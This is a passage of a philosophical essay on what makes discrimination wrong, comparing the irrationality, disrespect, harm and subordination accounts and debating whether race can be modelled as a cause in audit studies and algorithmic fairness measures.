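Kohler-Hausmann's definition leaves more room for such cases, since being white has a social meaning that people can act on. The man in the skirt belongs to the dominant sex, but she explains how someone could argue that the employers discriminated against him, because changing what people expect men and women to wear might make sex less of a source of inequality. Similarly, an employer who refuses to hire white people as cleaners because he thinks of cleaning as Black people's work both wrongs the white applicants and supports the racial hierarchy. The definition fits less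 well if the employer simply resents white people, because his decision does not rely on a ranking that places them at the bottom. The irrationality and counterfactual accounts explain a white applicant's complaint against him more directly.

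## Whether irrationality is what makes discrimination wrong

On the irrationality account, an employer who resents white applicants makes the same mistake as one who resents Black applicants, because race has no bearing on the job. An employer who dislikes people called Claire makes it too. Hu thinks the counterfactual account has the same implication, despite its attention to race.

### Hu's argument step by step

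In Phenomenal World, Hu criticized the usual interpretation of the résumé experiment, that the gap in callbacks is the direct effect of race.

1. An audit study compares applications that differ only in a sign of race. Anyone who calls the resulting gap the effect of race must think of race as something that can change while a person's schooling, work history and prospects stay the same.
2. Race in this sense is a surface trait, such as skin colour or having a name like Jamal.
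3. A surface trait with no ties to wider social facts has no bearing on whether someone can do a job.
4. A direct effect of race therefore shows only that the employer responded to something irrelevant.
5. If the direct effect is what makes the treatment wrongful discrimination, the wrong is a kind of irrationality.

Hu rejects this conclusion and blames the surface view of race for it.

Step 3 depends on the words "with no ties to wider social facts". In the United States a name like Jamal does have such ties, and an employer might use it to guess what kind of school an applicant went to. Kohler-Hausmann makes a related point about the two types of discrimination economists recognize, statistical and taste-based. In her view, an employer's distaste for a group counts as discrimination only where the groups differ so systematically in social and economic position that the employer could also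 use membership as a predictor. If race were a surface trait, statistical discrimination would be impossible and taste-based discrimination would be a personal quirk.

A defender of the counterfactual account can refuse the first step. Someone who swaps the flag outside an embassy changes only a piece of cloth, but passers-by may react to everything they associate with the country. In the same way, a researcher can change only the name on a résumé and still believe that employers react to what being Black means in the United States. (Whether the result then deserves to be called an effect of race is a separate dispute.)

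The defender can also accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, because what an audit detects is a separate question from what makes the treatment wrong. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman answers the two questions differently. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), she gives a causal definition, on which people discriminate on the basis of a trait when perceiving it causes them to treat someone differently than they otherwise would have. But she thinks race and sex need special protection because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them, which has nothing to do with irrationality.

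Hu's argument therefore works only against people who think the effect of race is itself the wrong and needs no further explanation. They still have to say why it matters that race, rather than some other irrelevant feature, made the difference.

### Earlobes, freckles and first names

If irrationality were enough for wrongful discrimination, treating people differently for any irrelevant reason would qualify. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes would discriminate in the same sense as one who rejects Black applicants, and so would a shopkeeper who gives free newspapers to people with freckles.

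Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that the earlobe rejection may be wrong for other reasons. For example, it may be unfair to expect applicants to hide their ears or have surgery to suit one person's taste. But this complaint does not depend on how anyone else treats people with attached earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then imagine a society in which people with attached earlobes grow up hearing that they are suited to the humanities and not to maths, and tend to choose their departments accordingly. A rejection for attached earlobes seems much worse in that society than in ours, yet it is no more irrational. It may even be less irrational, since earlobes would help predict what someone has studied.

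Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit compared Emily with Lakisha. Hu's own example is an audit nobody has run, which would compare Katie with Claire. For all anyone knows, employers favour Katies. Hu argues that if discrimination were just irrationality, the second audit might be the more interesting one, because a gap between Katies and Claires would be so strange.

Suppose an audit found that employers favour Katies over Claires by as much as they favoured Emilys over Lakishas. The irrationality account has to treat the two results as equally serious cases of the same wrong, and few people would agree. Claire has lost as good a chance of a job as Lakisha has, but unlike Lakisha, she has no reason to expect landlords or the police to disfavour her too. This argument holds even if researchers choose their audits by what they expect to find and how many people it would affect, so that their choices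 are little evidence of what makes discrimination wrong.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that anyone who cannot distinguish discrimination from irrationality has to explain why the state should use its coercive power against some classifications and not others. A partial answer is that asking employers for relevant reasons helps uncover prejudice, because an employer who cannot give one may be hiding a prejudice. But this answer treats irrationality only as evidence of wrongful discrimination, not as what makes it wrong.

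Pinto (2021), in *Arbitrariness as Discrimination*, defends the opposite view, that irrational distinctions are discriminatory whatever trait they use. In one of her examples, a law faculty turns down Steve, a promising scholar, because its younger members fear that his many publications will raise the standard for their own tenure. In another, Dan, a lawyer, has to recommend the interns who do the best research. He recommends those who stay longest at the office, because his parents taught him that such people make the best employees. None of the people who lose out belongs to a vulnerable group.

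Pinto counts the decision by Steve's colleagues as irrational because their reason has nothing to do with the purpose of filling the post and nothing else justifies it. They are not irrational in the ordinary sense, since they know what they are doing. Her main argument is about autonomy. A minimum driving age excludes some capable drivers, but whoever set it was trying to track a relevant ability. Dan's rule is not based on the interns' abilities, so in Pinto's view it fails to treat them with equal concern and respect.

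Steve and the interns have a reasonable complaint, and "discrimination" may be a fair word for it. But Pinto thinks the worst kind of discrimination is drawing distinctions that demean disadvantaged people, not drawing arbitrary ones. So even on her view, irrationality does not explain why Lakisha's complaint is more serious than Steve's.

Foran (2022) argues in *Grounding unlawful discrimination* that a trait should count as a ground of unlawful discrimination if it is generally morally irrelevant and also socially salient, meaning that people commonly hold attitudes about it that rank some people above others. Attached earlobes meet the first condition but not the second. The two conditions give the law a principled limit on which traits count, although only the second distinguishes race from earlobes.

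### One mistake, repeated everywhere

The best reply for the irrationality account is that the earlobe case looks trivial only because just one officer rejects people this way. If every university rejected people for having attached earlobes, it would do them serious harm, though the reason would be just as silly.

Software makes this less far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A program trained on these data may learn to reject applicants with that name. Suppose the name is irrelevant and is not a proxy for race. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that the arbitrariness of the bank's decision is not itself a moral problem. But if every other lender uses the same program, or trains its own on the same data, Jamila cannot borrow from anyone. Creel and Hellman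 call this systemic exclusion and think it can be wrong.

A good borrower's chance of being rejected by every lender depends heavily on whether the lenders make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good borrower is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same program, the chance is one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a fairness measure applied to one lender at a time cannot detect the difference.

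This example does not show that the irrationality is what makes the exclusion wrong. If the lenders switched to the most accurate program available, it would still misjudge some people, and those people would still be unable to borrow from anyone. They would have much the same complaint as Jamila. The main difference is that the lenders could say that the new program serves their aims, whereas they could not say this about rejecting Jamilas.

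The reply also reintroduces social structure, because the harm depends on how many lenders share a program and how much people need credit. But this structure need not be a racial hierarchy, since nobody has to look down on Jamilas, and Jamilas may never find out that they have something in common.

Systemic exclusion and racial stratification can also reinforce each other. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) links systemic exclusion to a pattern in which existing disadvantage causes further disadvantage. It argues that algorithms are likely to strengthen this pattern because they are good at finding and exploiting existing social patterns. When they do, the people excluded everywhere will often be those already disadvantaged by racial stratification. The structural account explains the wrong in such cases better than it explains the wrong in Jamila's case.

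### When the statistics are right

Irrationality also does not seem necessary for wrongful discrimination. Suppose an employer needs people who know a certain computer program, which applicants do not mention on their résumés. The employer knows that 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have learned it. Interviews are expensive, so the employer interviews only white applicants and finds six suitable people in every ten interviews instead of five. The employer has made no mistake, but a Black applicant who knows the program never gets the chance to prove it, and most people would say she has suffered racial discrimination.

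Race and sex often help to predict things that employers and lenders reasonably want to know, though Hellman notes that US courts sometimes justify the ban on using these traits by saying they are irrelevant. She concludes that US law and the moral norms behind it restrict the use of these traits whether that use is rational or irrational, and she thinks they are right to do so.

The legal philosopher John Gardner explained how this could be in *Discrimination: the Good, the Bad, and the Wrongful* (2018). Some discrimination is objectionable because the discriminator has no valid reason for it. In other cases the discriminator has a valid reason but ought to disregard it. Gardner thought society and the law have to choose which reasons to exclude. The employer above has a valid reason to discriminate, because it improves the chance of finding someone suitable, but may not act on that reason.

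A defender of the irrationality account could accept that the employer did nothing discriminatory and direct the complaint at whatever caused the gap in skills. Becker's definition suggests this response. It is consistent, but it does not address the applicant's treatment by this employer, who could have asked her what she knew. The philosopher David Grant, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a related problem evidentiary unfairness. Poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that predict repayment, such as an address in a good neighbourhood, so they struggle to show that they are good risks.

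Relying on accurate generalizations about groups is sometimes acceptable. Hellman accepts a minimum driving age of 16, though it disadvantages young people who would drive well. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that fairness sometimes requires us to ignore real differences, as when every airline passenger must have their bags scanned although some pose much less risk than others. A theory of wrongful discrimination has to explain, without appealing to accuracy, why licensing authorities may use age in a way that employers may not use race.

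### Could accurate generalizations still be irrational?

Defenders of the irrationality account have two ways of arguing that the employer in the last example was irrational after all.

One response is to question the data behind generalizations that people call accurate. An employer who interviews only white applicants never learns how Black applicants would have done, so if the gap in skills closes, nothing will correct the employer's outdated figures. Arrest records can mislead in a different way, as the COMPAS dispute showed. These are good reasons to distrust many such generalizations. But an employer who checks the figures every year would escape the criticism, and the rejected applicant's complaint would be almost as strong.

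The other argument is about how much evidence a belief requires. People often want more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. A host may be content to guess that a cake contains no nuts until a guest mentions an allergy. According to the view called moral encroachment, moral stakes also raise the amount of evidence required. Rima Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019), argues that people who hold racist beliefs have failed to consider that they might be mistaken and have also ignored the risk of wronging someone.

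Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), imagines someone who assumes a Salvadoran man at a school is a janitor because most of the Salvadorans there are janitors. Bolinger argues that accepting this conclusion on such evidence is irrational, even though it may well be true, because of the harm a mistake would do him. Members of the group are also more likely than other people to face such mistakes, because so many others draw the same inference.

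This plausibly explains what is wrong with jumping to conclusions about people. It is less useful against the employer, who does not have to believe that any particular Black applicant lacks the skill. The employer can believe only that the applicant has a 50% chance of having it, which is what the evidence supports, and still interview someone whose chance is 60%. Lending programs work this way too, since they produce probabilities.

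Moral encroachment also relies on a moral judgement that the irrationality account cannot supply. If judgements based on race require more evidence than judgements based on earlobes, it must be because mistakes about race do more damage or show less respect. Explaining why they do would already explain much of what is wrong with racial discrimination, and the charge of irrationality would follow from that explanation.

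### How accurate are people's beliefs about groups?

These difficulties would matter less in practice if employers and judges usually held false beliefs about different groups. Much of the evidence on whether they do is indirect, because researchers seldom ask them what they believe about each group.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied laws that stop employers from asking about convictions on application forms. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Before the laws, white applicants to companies that asked about convictions received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those companies removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers relied on exaggerated impressions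 of real racial differences in conviction rates.

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated how often defendants in Miami and Philadelphia committed misconduct after release when judges had nearly detained them. Among these defendants, white people committed misconduct more often than Black people, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The bias was larger among inexperienced and part-time judges. They also found some evidence that judges relied on stereotypes that exaggerated the danger of releasing Black defendants.

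Better information does not always solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alex Albright's study of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores but could depart from them. The judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

Although these studies cannot establish what share of people's beliefs about groups are accurate, they suggest that a good deal of real discrimination would be wrong on the irrationality account. But if Agan and Starr are right, employers were exaggerating a real difference, so correcting their beliefs would probably narrow the gap in callbacks without closing it. The irrationality account would give no reason to object to the remaining gap.

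### Disrespect

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that wrongful discrimination fails to respect a person's standing as a person. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, explains that a discriminator can do this by not recognizing that the victim's moral worth is equal to everyone else's, or by not treating the victim as an individual.

Beigang illustrates the second failure with a landlord who assumes that people of a certain religion do not pay their rent reliably. An applicant of that religion provides proof of a secure job and good references from previous landlords, but the landlord still turns him down. Besides reasoning badly, the landlord has ignored what the applicant has chosen to do with his life. Eidelson's view allows some uses of group statistics, so long as the decision-maker also gives reasonable weight to available evidence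 of this kind. On this view, the employer who refused to interview Black applicants is at fault for refusing to look at such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Eidelson has also challenged the idea that only socially salient traits can be grounds of discrimination. The disrespect account may therefore support the person with attached earlobes more than other accounts do.

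Beigang uses Eidelson's theory to revise counterfactual fairness. His example is a government department that predicts people's accident rates to decide who should get a driving licence. Severe visual impairment makes people worse drivers, so an impaired person's prediction would be different if they could see well. The predictions therefore violate counterfactual fairness, but using them seems perfectly fair.

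Beigang's alternative, *causal relevance fairness*, allows a protected trait to influence a prediction only as much as it influences the thing predicted. Let *A* be the trait, with *a* for having it and *a′* for not having it. Let *X* be the other recorded facts about the person, *Y* the real outcome and *Ŷ* the prediction. The effect of the trait on the outcome is

*α*(*Y*) = P(*Y*(*a*) | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) − P(*Y*(*a′*) | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*),

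which is the chance of the outcome for a person with the trait, minus the chance that the same person would have had without it. The effect on the prediction, *α*(*Ŷ*), has the same form. The system is fair if

*α*(*Ŷ*) ≤ *α*(*Y*).

If an impairment raises someone's real chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, the department may raise its prediction by up to 8 points. An increase of 15 points would be unfair. When the trait has no effect on the outcome, the rule is the same as counterfactual fairness.

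The revision handles the driving licence well, but it captures only part of Eidelson's idea. Suppose belonging to the applicant's religion really raised every member's chance of missing a payment by one percentage point. A landlord who adjusted for exactly that and threw away all references unread would satisfy the rule while ignoring evidence that Eidelson wants him to consider.

The rule may also be less protective than Beigang suggests. He says that race has no effect on reoffending, because racial differences in crime rates disappear when researchers control for socioeconomic factors. But if race influences a person's income and neighbourhood, controlling for them shows only that race has no *direct* effect, whereas Beigang's formula measures the whole effect. If prejudiced employers cause some Black borrowers to default, the formula lets a lender take all of that effect into account.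 The rule then forbids the lender only from exaggerating the effect, which was already wrong on the irrationality account.

Beigang sets aside Eidelson's other requirement, recognition of equal moral worth, because it is unclear how an automated system could fail to recognize someone's worth. But the people who choose the system can fail to recognize it. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They propose comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A court that detains three harmless people for every dangerous one it releases has decided how to balance the two errors. If the ratio is different for another group, that is initial evidence that the court cares about one group less.

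It is only initial evidence, as the earlier loan example shows. The lender in that example approved everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers rejected | 12 | 24 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 14 | 8 |
| Good borrowers rejected for each bad one approved | 0.86 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 68% |

The ratios are very different, although the lender gave each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. To equalize them by changing only its decisions about group B, the lender would have to approve about 19 people in that group with a 40% chance of repaying, while rejecting everyone in group A with the same chance. Hellman made the general point in 2020 that the ratio depends on how common the outcome is in each group as well as on how much the decision-maker cares about each error, so unequal ratios suggest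 unfairness without proving it. They are a good reason to ask how the lender chose its threshold.

### Demeaning treatment

In Hellman's own account, discrimination is wrong when it expresses the idea that some people are worth less. Treating people differently by race often expresses this because of how people have used race in the past. Treating them differently by the first letter of their surname may be foolish, but in most societies it does not carry that meaning. Pinto reports Hellman's example of an employer who requires women, but not men, to wear make-up. The rule demeans women because it treats their bodies as ornaments for others to enjoy, whereas setting different hair lengths for men and women need not be demeaning.

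This account explains what is wrong with the accurate employer's conduct better than the irrationality account does. By refusing to interview any Black applicants, the employer implies that it is not worth finding out what they can do. The account also explains why the Katie and Claire audit seems unimportant, since preferring Katies implies nothing like this about Claires.

None of the fairness measures in this debate tests for meaning, so researchers have to look for it more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who compared online searches for different first names. Results about arrest records came up 25% more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. She could count the results, but someone still has to judge whether they are demeaning. The account is also harder to apply to a credit score that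 only the lender sees, because a hidden number may not express anything to anyone.

### Harm

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Ferracioli, in a review of his 2014 book *Born Free and Equal?*, describes his theory as "desert-prioritarian". On such a theory, a harm matters more if the person who suffers it is already badly off, and what people deserve also counts. Lakisha's rejection would then usually be worse than Claire's, because Black applicants are on average already worse off and the harms accumulate.

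The harm account supports measuring consequences, and the same error rate can have different consequences depending on how a tool is used. A false positive from COMPAS takes away someone's freedom if a court uses the tool to decide whom to keep in prison, but gives someone help they did not need if the court uses it to offer support with housing or addiction. Robert Long, another philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that fairness means giving equal weight to the harms of error for each group, and that the threshold should vary between groups when those harms differ. For instance, a high bail payment may be a greater burden on a poor family than on a rich one.

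Discrimination that leaves its victim better off is a problem for a theory based on harm. Suppose an employer rejects a woman for being Black, and the next day she finds a better job that she would otherwise have missed. She seems to have a complaint even though she is better off. A defender of the theory can point to the risk the employer took with her prospects, or to the harm that such employers do in general, but neither reply is based on what actually happened to her.

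### Subordination and lost freedom

The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau doubts that every case of wrongful discrimination is wrong for the same reason. In *Faces of Inequality*, she argues that discrimination can subordinate people unfairly, take away a freedom they have a right to, or deny them something they need to be equal members of society.

Moreau means the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback. In an earlier version of her theory, which Pinto summarizes, she argues that people should be able to choose where to live and work regardless of these traits and other people's assumptions about them. A shopkeeper who likes freckles takes very little of this freedom from anyone. An employer who screens out Black applicants takes more, especially if other employers do the same. A Black job-seeker then has to consider her race whenever she decides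 where to apply, whether or not the employers' statistics are accurate.

This part of Moreau's theory would favour measuring opportunities across a whole market, for example by counting how many qualified people in each group get no offers from anyone. Subordination calls for examining how a system treats people who are already disadvantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a predictive model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. They think endorsing such a model reinforces unjust social structures, especially when past injustice is why the model works less well.

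The lender in the table made correct decisions about 74% of group A and 68% of group B. Suppose records of rent payments would let it identify 6 of the 24 good borrowers in group B whom it now rejects. Its accuracy for group B would rise to 74%, and it would earn an extra $6,000. If the records cost $8,000, the lender has no commercial reason to buy them, and on the irrationality account it does nothing wrong by refusing. On Lazar and Stone's view, members of group B have a complaint if the group is disadvantaged, because the lender could judge them more accurately without judging anyone in group A less accurately.

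## Whether race can be isolated as a cause

Most theories of what makes discrimination wrong do not settle whether an employer or lender treated a particular person worse because of race. The usual way to find out is to change race, in an experiment or a causal model, and hold everything else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this makes no sense for race or sex, because much of what is held fixed is part of what race and sex are.

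### The modularity argument

Their argument has five steps. (Mossé and colleagues give a shorter version in order to answer it.)

1. An employer discriminates directly against someone because of race only if that person's race causes the employer to treat them worse.
2. A variable in a causal model can be a cause only if a researcher could, at least in principle, change it without also changing the other variables or the way they work. This is the assumption of modularity.
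3. Race consists partly of social facts that causal models list as its effects, such as where people live, which schools they attend and what others expect of them.
4. Changing those facts therefore changes what race is, so race is not modular.
5. It follows that a causal model cannot represent racial discrimination.

Researchers rely on the second step whenever they calculate a direct effect, as in the Berkeley case. A model that listed colour as a cause of shade, for example, would not be modular. Repainting a red object blue also changes its exact shade, perhaps from crimson to cyan, so the model would represent one change as two, and no experiment could separate them.

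The third step is the most open to dispute. Some constructivists hold the "thin" view that society made certain features important, but a person's race depends only on their appearance and ancestry. If so, schools and neighbourhoods are separate from race, and the argument fails. The argument needs a "thick" view, such as the philosopher Paul Taylor's, on which a person's race also includes the conditions of work, housing and insurance that go with their appearance and ancestry.

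Thick views can seem to make race too easy to change. A white student who enrols at Howard, a historically Black university, does not become Black. Mossé and colleagues reply that a fact can be part of what makes up race even if changing it alone would not change anyone's race. They add that thin views have trouble with people who pass as members of another race.

### Catholics and the Pope

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the argument using Catholicism, because few people think of being Catholic as a bodily trait. In their example, a researcher wants to know how being Catholic affects someone's chance of getting a job, apart from any effect of believing in papal infallibility, the doctrine that the Pope cannot be wrong when he formally defines a matter of faith.

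A researcher can easily arrange this for an individual by telling an employer that an applicant is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then observing what the employer does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to this experiment.

They object that the researcher has not measured the effect of Catholicism without the Pope, because the Pope remains part of Catholicism as a social category whatever one applicant believes. An employer who hears that she rejects infallibility is still hearing about a Catholic doctrine. If the Pope gave up his claim to infallibility and abolished his own office, "Catholic" would mean something else, and nobody could assume that it would affect employers as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion, and then asking about the properties of water.

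Pearl has answered similar objections to modularity by saying that researchers only need to be able to represent a change in the model, even if they cannot make it physically. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that changing part of a social category, even in imagination, produces a different category with effects that the old model cannot predict.

This is a strong argument against large imagined changes. Some researchers ask what the effect of race would be if Black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. Being Black would mean something different in that society, so a model of our society is a poor guide to it. The argument is weaker against a small experiment, because changing the name on one résumé doesn't change what it means to be Black in Chicago. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that researchers care about individual cases only as evidence about the category.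 But a résumé can be evidence of how employers respond to the category as it now is, which is what most people want to learn from an audit.

### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Several defenders of causal methods have looked for something close to race that researchers can change separately. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed the decision-maker's perception of race. In an audit, the employer's belief about the applicant's race is what matters.

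Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees with that much but sees two problems. Greiner and Rubin's method requires researchers to specify who makes the decision and when that person first perceives the applicant's race, yet we can recognize discrimination in an audit without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee. Perception also cannot replace race throughout a model. If earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications, this employer's perception of her race did not cause that. Mossé and colleagues add that the same difficulty arises for perception. If names and schools are part of race, perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving their name and school.

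Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compared race to a bundle of sticks, of which an experiment changes one or two, such as a name. Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one stick may change the others. For example, an audit could send employers in a city so many applications from people named Jamal that they changed their minds about who has that name. That is unlikely in a small study. Weinberger's more serious criticism is that the comparison does not explain why researchers change the name in the way they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted names that carried information about race, which makes the names proxies for race rather than parts of it.

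Weinberger's model has race, a signal of race (here, the applicant's name) and an outcome. An ordinary intervention on the name would cut its connection with race, so the employer could no longer infer race from it. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the researcher instead gives the applicant the name they would probably have had if they were of another race. The employer responds as though the applicant's race had changed, so the researcher learns about the effect of race without changing anyone's race.

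He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. A researcher who wants to know whether a painting is expensive because it is authentic can't turn a forgery into an original, but could describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is valuable only because of how people treat art, yet it is not the same as the label. Similarly, race can be a social construct without being identical to the signs people recognize it by.

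The idea also covers studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that darkness blocks the signal by keeping officers from seeing a driver's race. A larger disparity in daylight would suggest that officers use race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger himself describes where the method fails. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many audience members liked the male Clinton less than the real one and wondered why he smiled so much. This does not prove that viewers of the real debate were free of sexism, because people read a smile differently on a man. A better experiment might have the actor smile less, but then he should perhaps also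 stand, joke and interrupt differently. Weinberger thinks that once the list of changes has no clear end, the question of what Clinton's sex caused has no precise meaning. He puts the résumé experiment at the other extreme, because the employer sees only a sheet of paper and gets information about race from a single line.

Mossé and colleagues doubt that the résumé case is so simple. They cite evidence, summarized by Hu, that a Black-sounding name changes how people interpret an applicant's home town, university and work experience. They also argue that Weinberger can keep his model modular only if he counts every such feature as a signal of race and none as part of it. That would leave him with the thin view of race, which the modularity argument was never an objection to.

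### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view but still try to model race as a cause. They attribute the difficulty to an unstated assumption that everything relevant has to go into one model at one level of detail.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, "because the object was crimson" and "because the object was red" are both correct explanations. A detailed model of the bird lists shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler model lists only red and blue. A rule they call an alignment connects the two models by matching crimson and scarlet with red, and cyan and turquoise with blue.

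The simpler model is trustworthy if it is causally consistent with the detailed one. To check, we can change crimson to cyan in the detailed model, see what the bird does and translate the result into the simpler model. We should get the same answer if we translate first and then change red to blue. We do get the same answer for this bird, because it stops pecking either way. If it pecked at crimson and ignored scarlet, "red" would be a misleading summary of what it responds to.

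Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade. This doesn't violate modularity, because modularity has to hold only within each model, and red and crimson never appear in the same model.

On this approach, race corresponds to red. The detailed model lists facts about a person, such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history. A theory of race provides the alignment by specifying which combinations of these facts make someone Black or white. Changing a person's race means changing enough of these facts.

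Now take two résumés that differ only in the names Greg and Jamal. Many different people could have sent each one. Most people who could have sent Greg's are white, and most who could have sent Jamal's are Black. If the models are consistent, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé)).

The right-hand side is what an audit measures, and the left-hand side is the effect of race.

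The measured effect of race may depend on how a researcher signals it. A researcher could suggest that an applicant is Black by changing the name on a résumé, or by keeping the name and changing Harvard to Howard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original résumé gets a callback 12% of the time, and that this falls to 9% with the new name and 5% with the new university. The effect of race is then either three points or seven, whereas every change from red to blue had the same effect on the bird. The employer may also be reacting to what they think of the two universities apart from race. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that anyone who combines such results into one number needs a view about which differences matter morally. They consider it an open and largely empirical question whether race works consistently enough across many settings to be a useful cause.

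They also acknowledge that if few Jamals have a career exactly like Greg's, the audit compares typical white applicants with atypical Black ones. This may not matter to someone who thinks both applicants deserve the same response, but that belief is a moral reason for making the comparison.

Mossé and colleagues have a good answer to the formal objection. A researcher can believe that names and schools are part of race and still build a coherent causal model. But the model gives one clear answer only if different ways of changing race have similar effects, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

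### Keeping race fixed

Another response is to stop changing race altogether. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, ask what would explain a different outcome for someone whose race stays as it is. (Loftus was also one of the creators of counterfactual fairness.)

They use *backtracking counterfactuals*. The researcher leaves all the model's equations as they are and asks which other starting conditions would have led to the other outcome. Because the researcher does not intervene on race or any other variable, the method does not need modularity.

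In their example, an employer offers a job to everyone in the majority group, but to members of the minority only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose qualifications follow the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. A minority applicant who scores −1 would have to score more than one point higher to get an offer, while a majority applicant with the same score already has an offer.

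Bynum and colleagues turn this difference into measures of effort and opportunity. Effort is the distance between a person's actual situation and one in which they would get the offer. Opportunity is the range of qualifications with which they could get it. Let *S*\* be the qualifications a person might have had, *Ŷ*\* the decision they would then have received and *G* their group. The groups have equal opportunity if, for every decision *y* and every pair of groups *g* and *g′*,

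P(*S*\* | *Ŷ*\* = *y*, *G* = *g*) = P(*S*\* | *Ŷ*\* = *y*, *G* = *g′*).

The employer fails this test. If people could have had any qualifications on the bell curve, those who would get an offer would have an average score of 0 in the majority group and about 0.8 in the minority group.

This detects the double standard without estimating how anyone would have fared as a member of the other group. But the researcher still has to decide what people can change about themselves, and whether the score measures only relevant qualifications or also access to resources. The model also lists group membership and qualifications separately. Someone who thinks that schooling is part of race could object that varying the schooling behind a person's qualifications might also change their race. And a rejected applicant can't learn from the model whether she would have got the job if she were white.

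### What people perceive when they perceive race

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider the most popular of these proposals, that the cause is the perception of race. They argue that a researcher needs a theory of what that perception contains before testing for discrimination.

They imagine a society that divides people into witches and "muggles". Pointed hats and warts are signs of a witch, but the official test, borrowed from a Monty Python film, is whether she weighs less than a duck. An anthropologist shows people a woman moving her mouth and waving a small stick, and records whether they scream. In one version the woman has the hat and warts, and in the other she does not.

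When the woman has the hat and warts, viewers probably see a witch casting a spell with a wand. Without them, viewers probably see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The movements are identical, but the two groups think they have seen different actions, so the hat and warts change more than a single belief about her weight.

Psychologists have found similar effects with race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite work by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard, according to which people are more likely to regard a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. Clothes also affect what race people see. In an experiment by Jonathan Freeman and colleagues, which Rose also describes, people were more likely to classify a face as white when it appeared above a suit and tie than when the same face appeared above a janitor's overalls. Researchers therefore cannot treat clothes as a neutral background to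 hold fixed while they change race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to prosecutors. Suppose researchers compare how often prosecutors charge Black and white arrestees whose files are otherwise the same. Let *b* and *w* stand for perceiving the arrestee as Black or white, *x* for the rest of the file and *Y* for the decision to charge. The usual formula for the effect of race is

E[*Y*(*b*, *x*) − *Y*(*w*, *x*)].

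The formula uses the same *x* for both arrestees, but matching them in one respect makes them different in another. If both files show no previous arrests, a prosecutor who knows that police arrest Black people more often may find the Black arrestee's clean record surprising and the white arrestee's ordinary. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may be more surprised by the white arrestee. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore replace *x* with *bx* and *wx*, to show that a prosecutor reads the same facts differently depending on who they are about.

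Deciding what to match is therefore a moral choice, as it was in the résumé experiment. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of previous arrests. Under the usual method, this would count as discrimination against white people. But the prosecutors may be giving less weight to a Black arrestee's record because they think police arrest Black people too readily. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether they should make that allowance.

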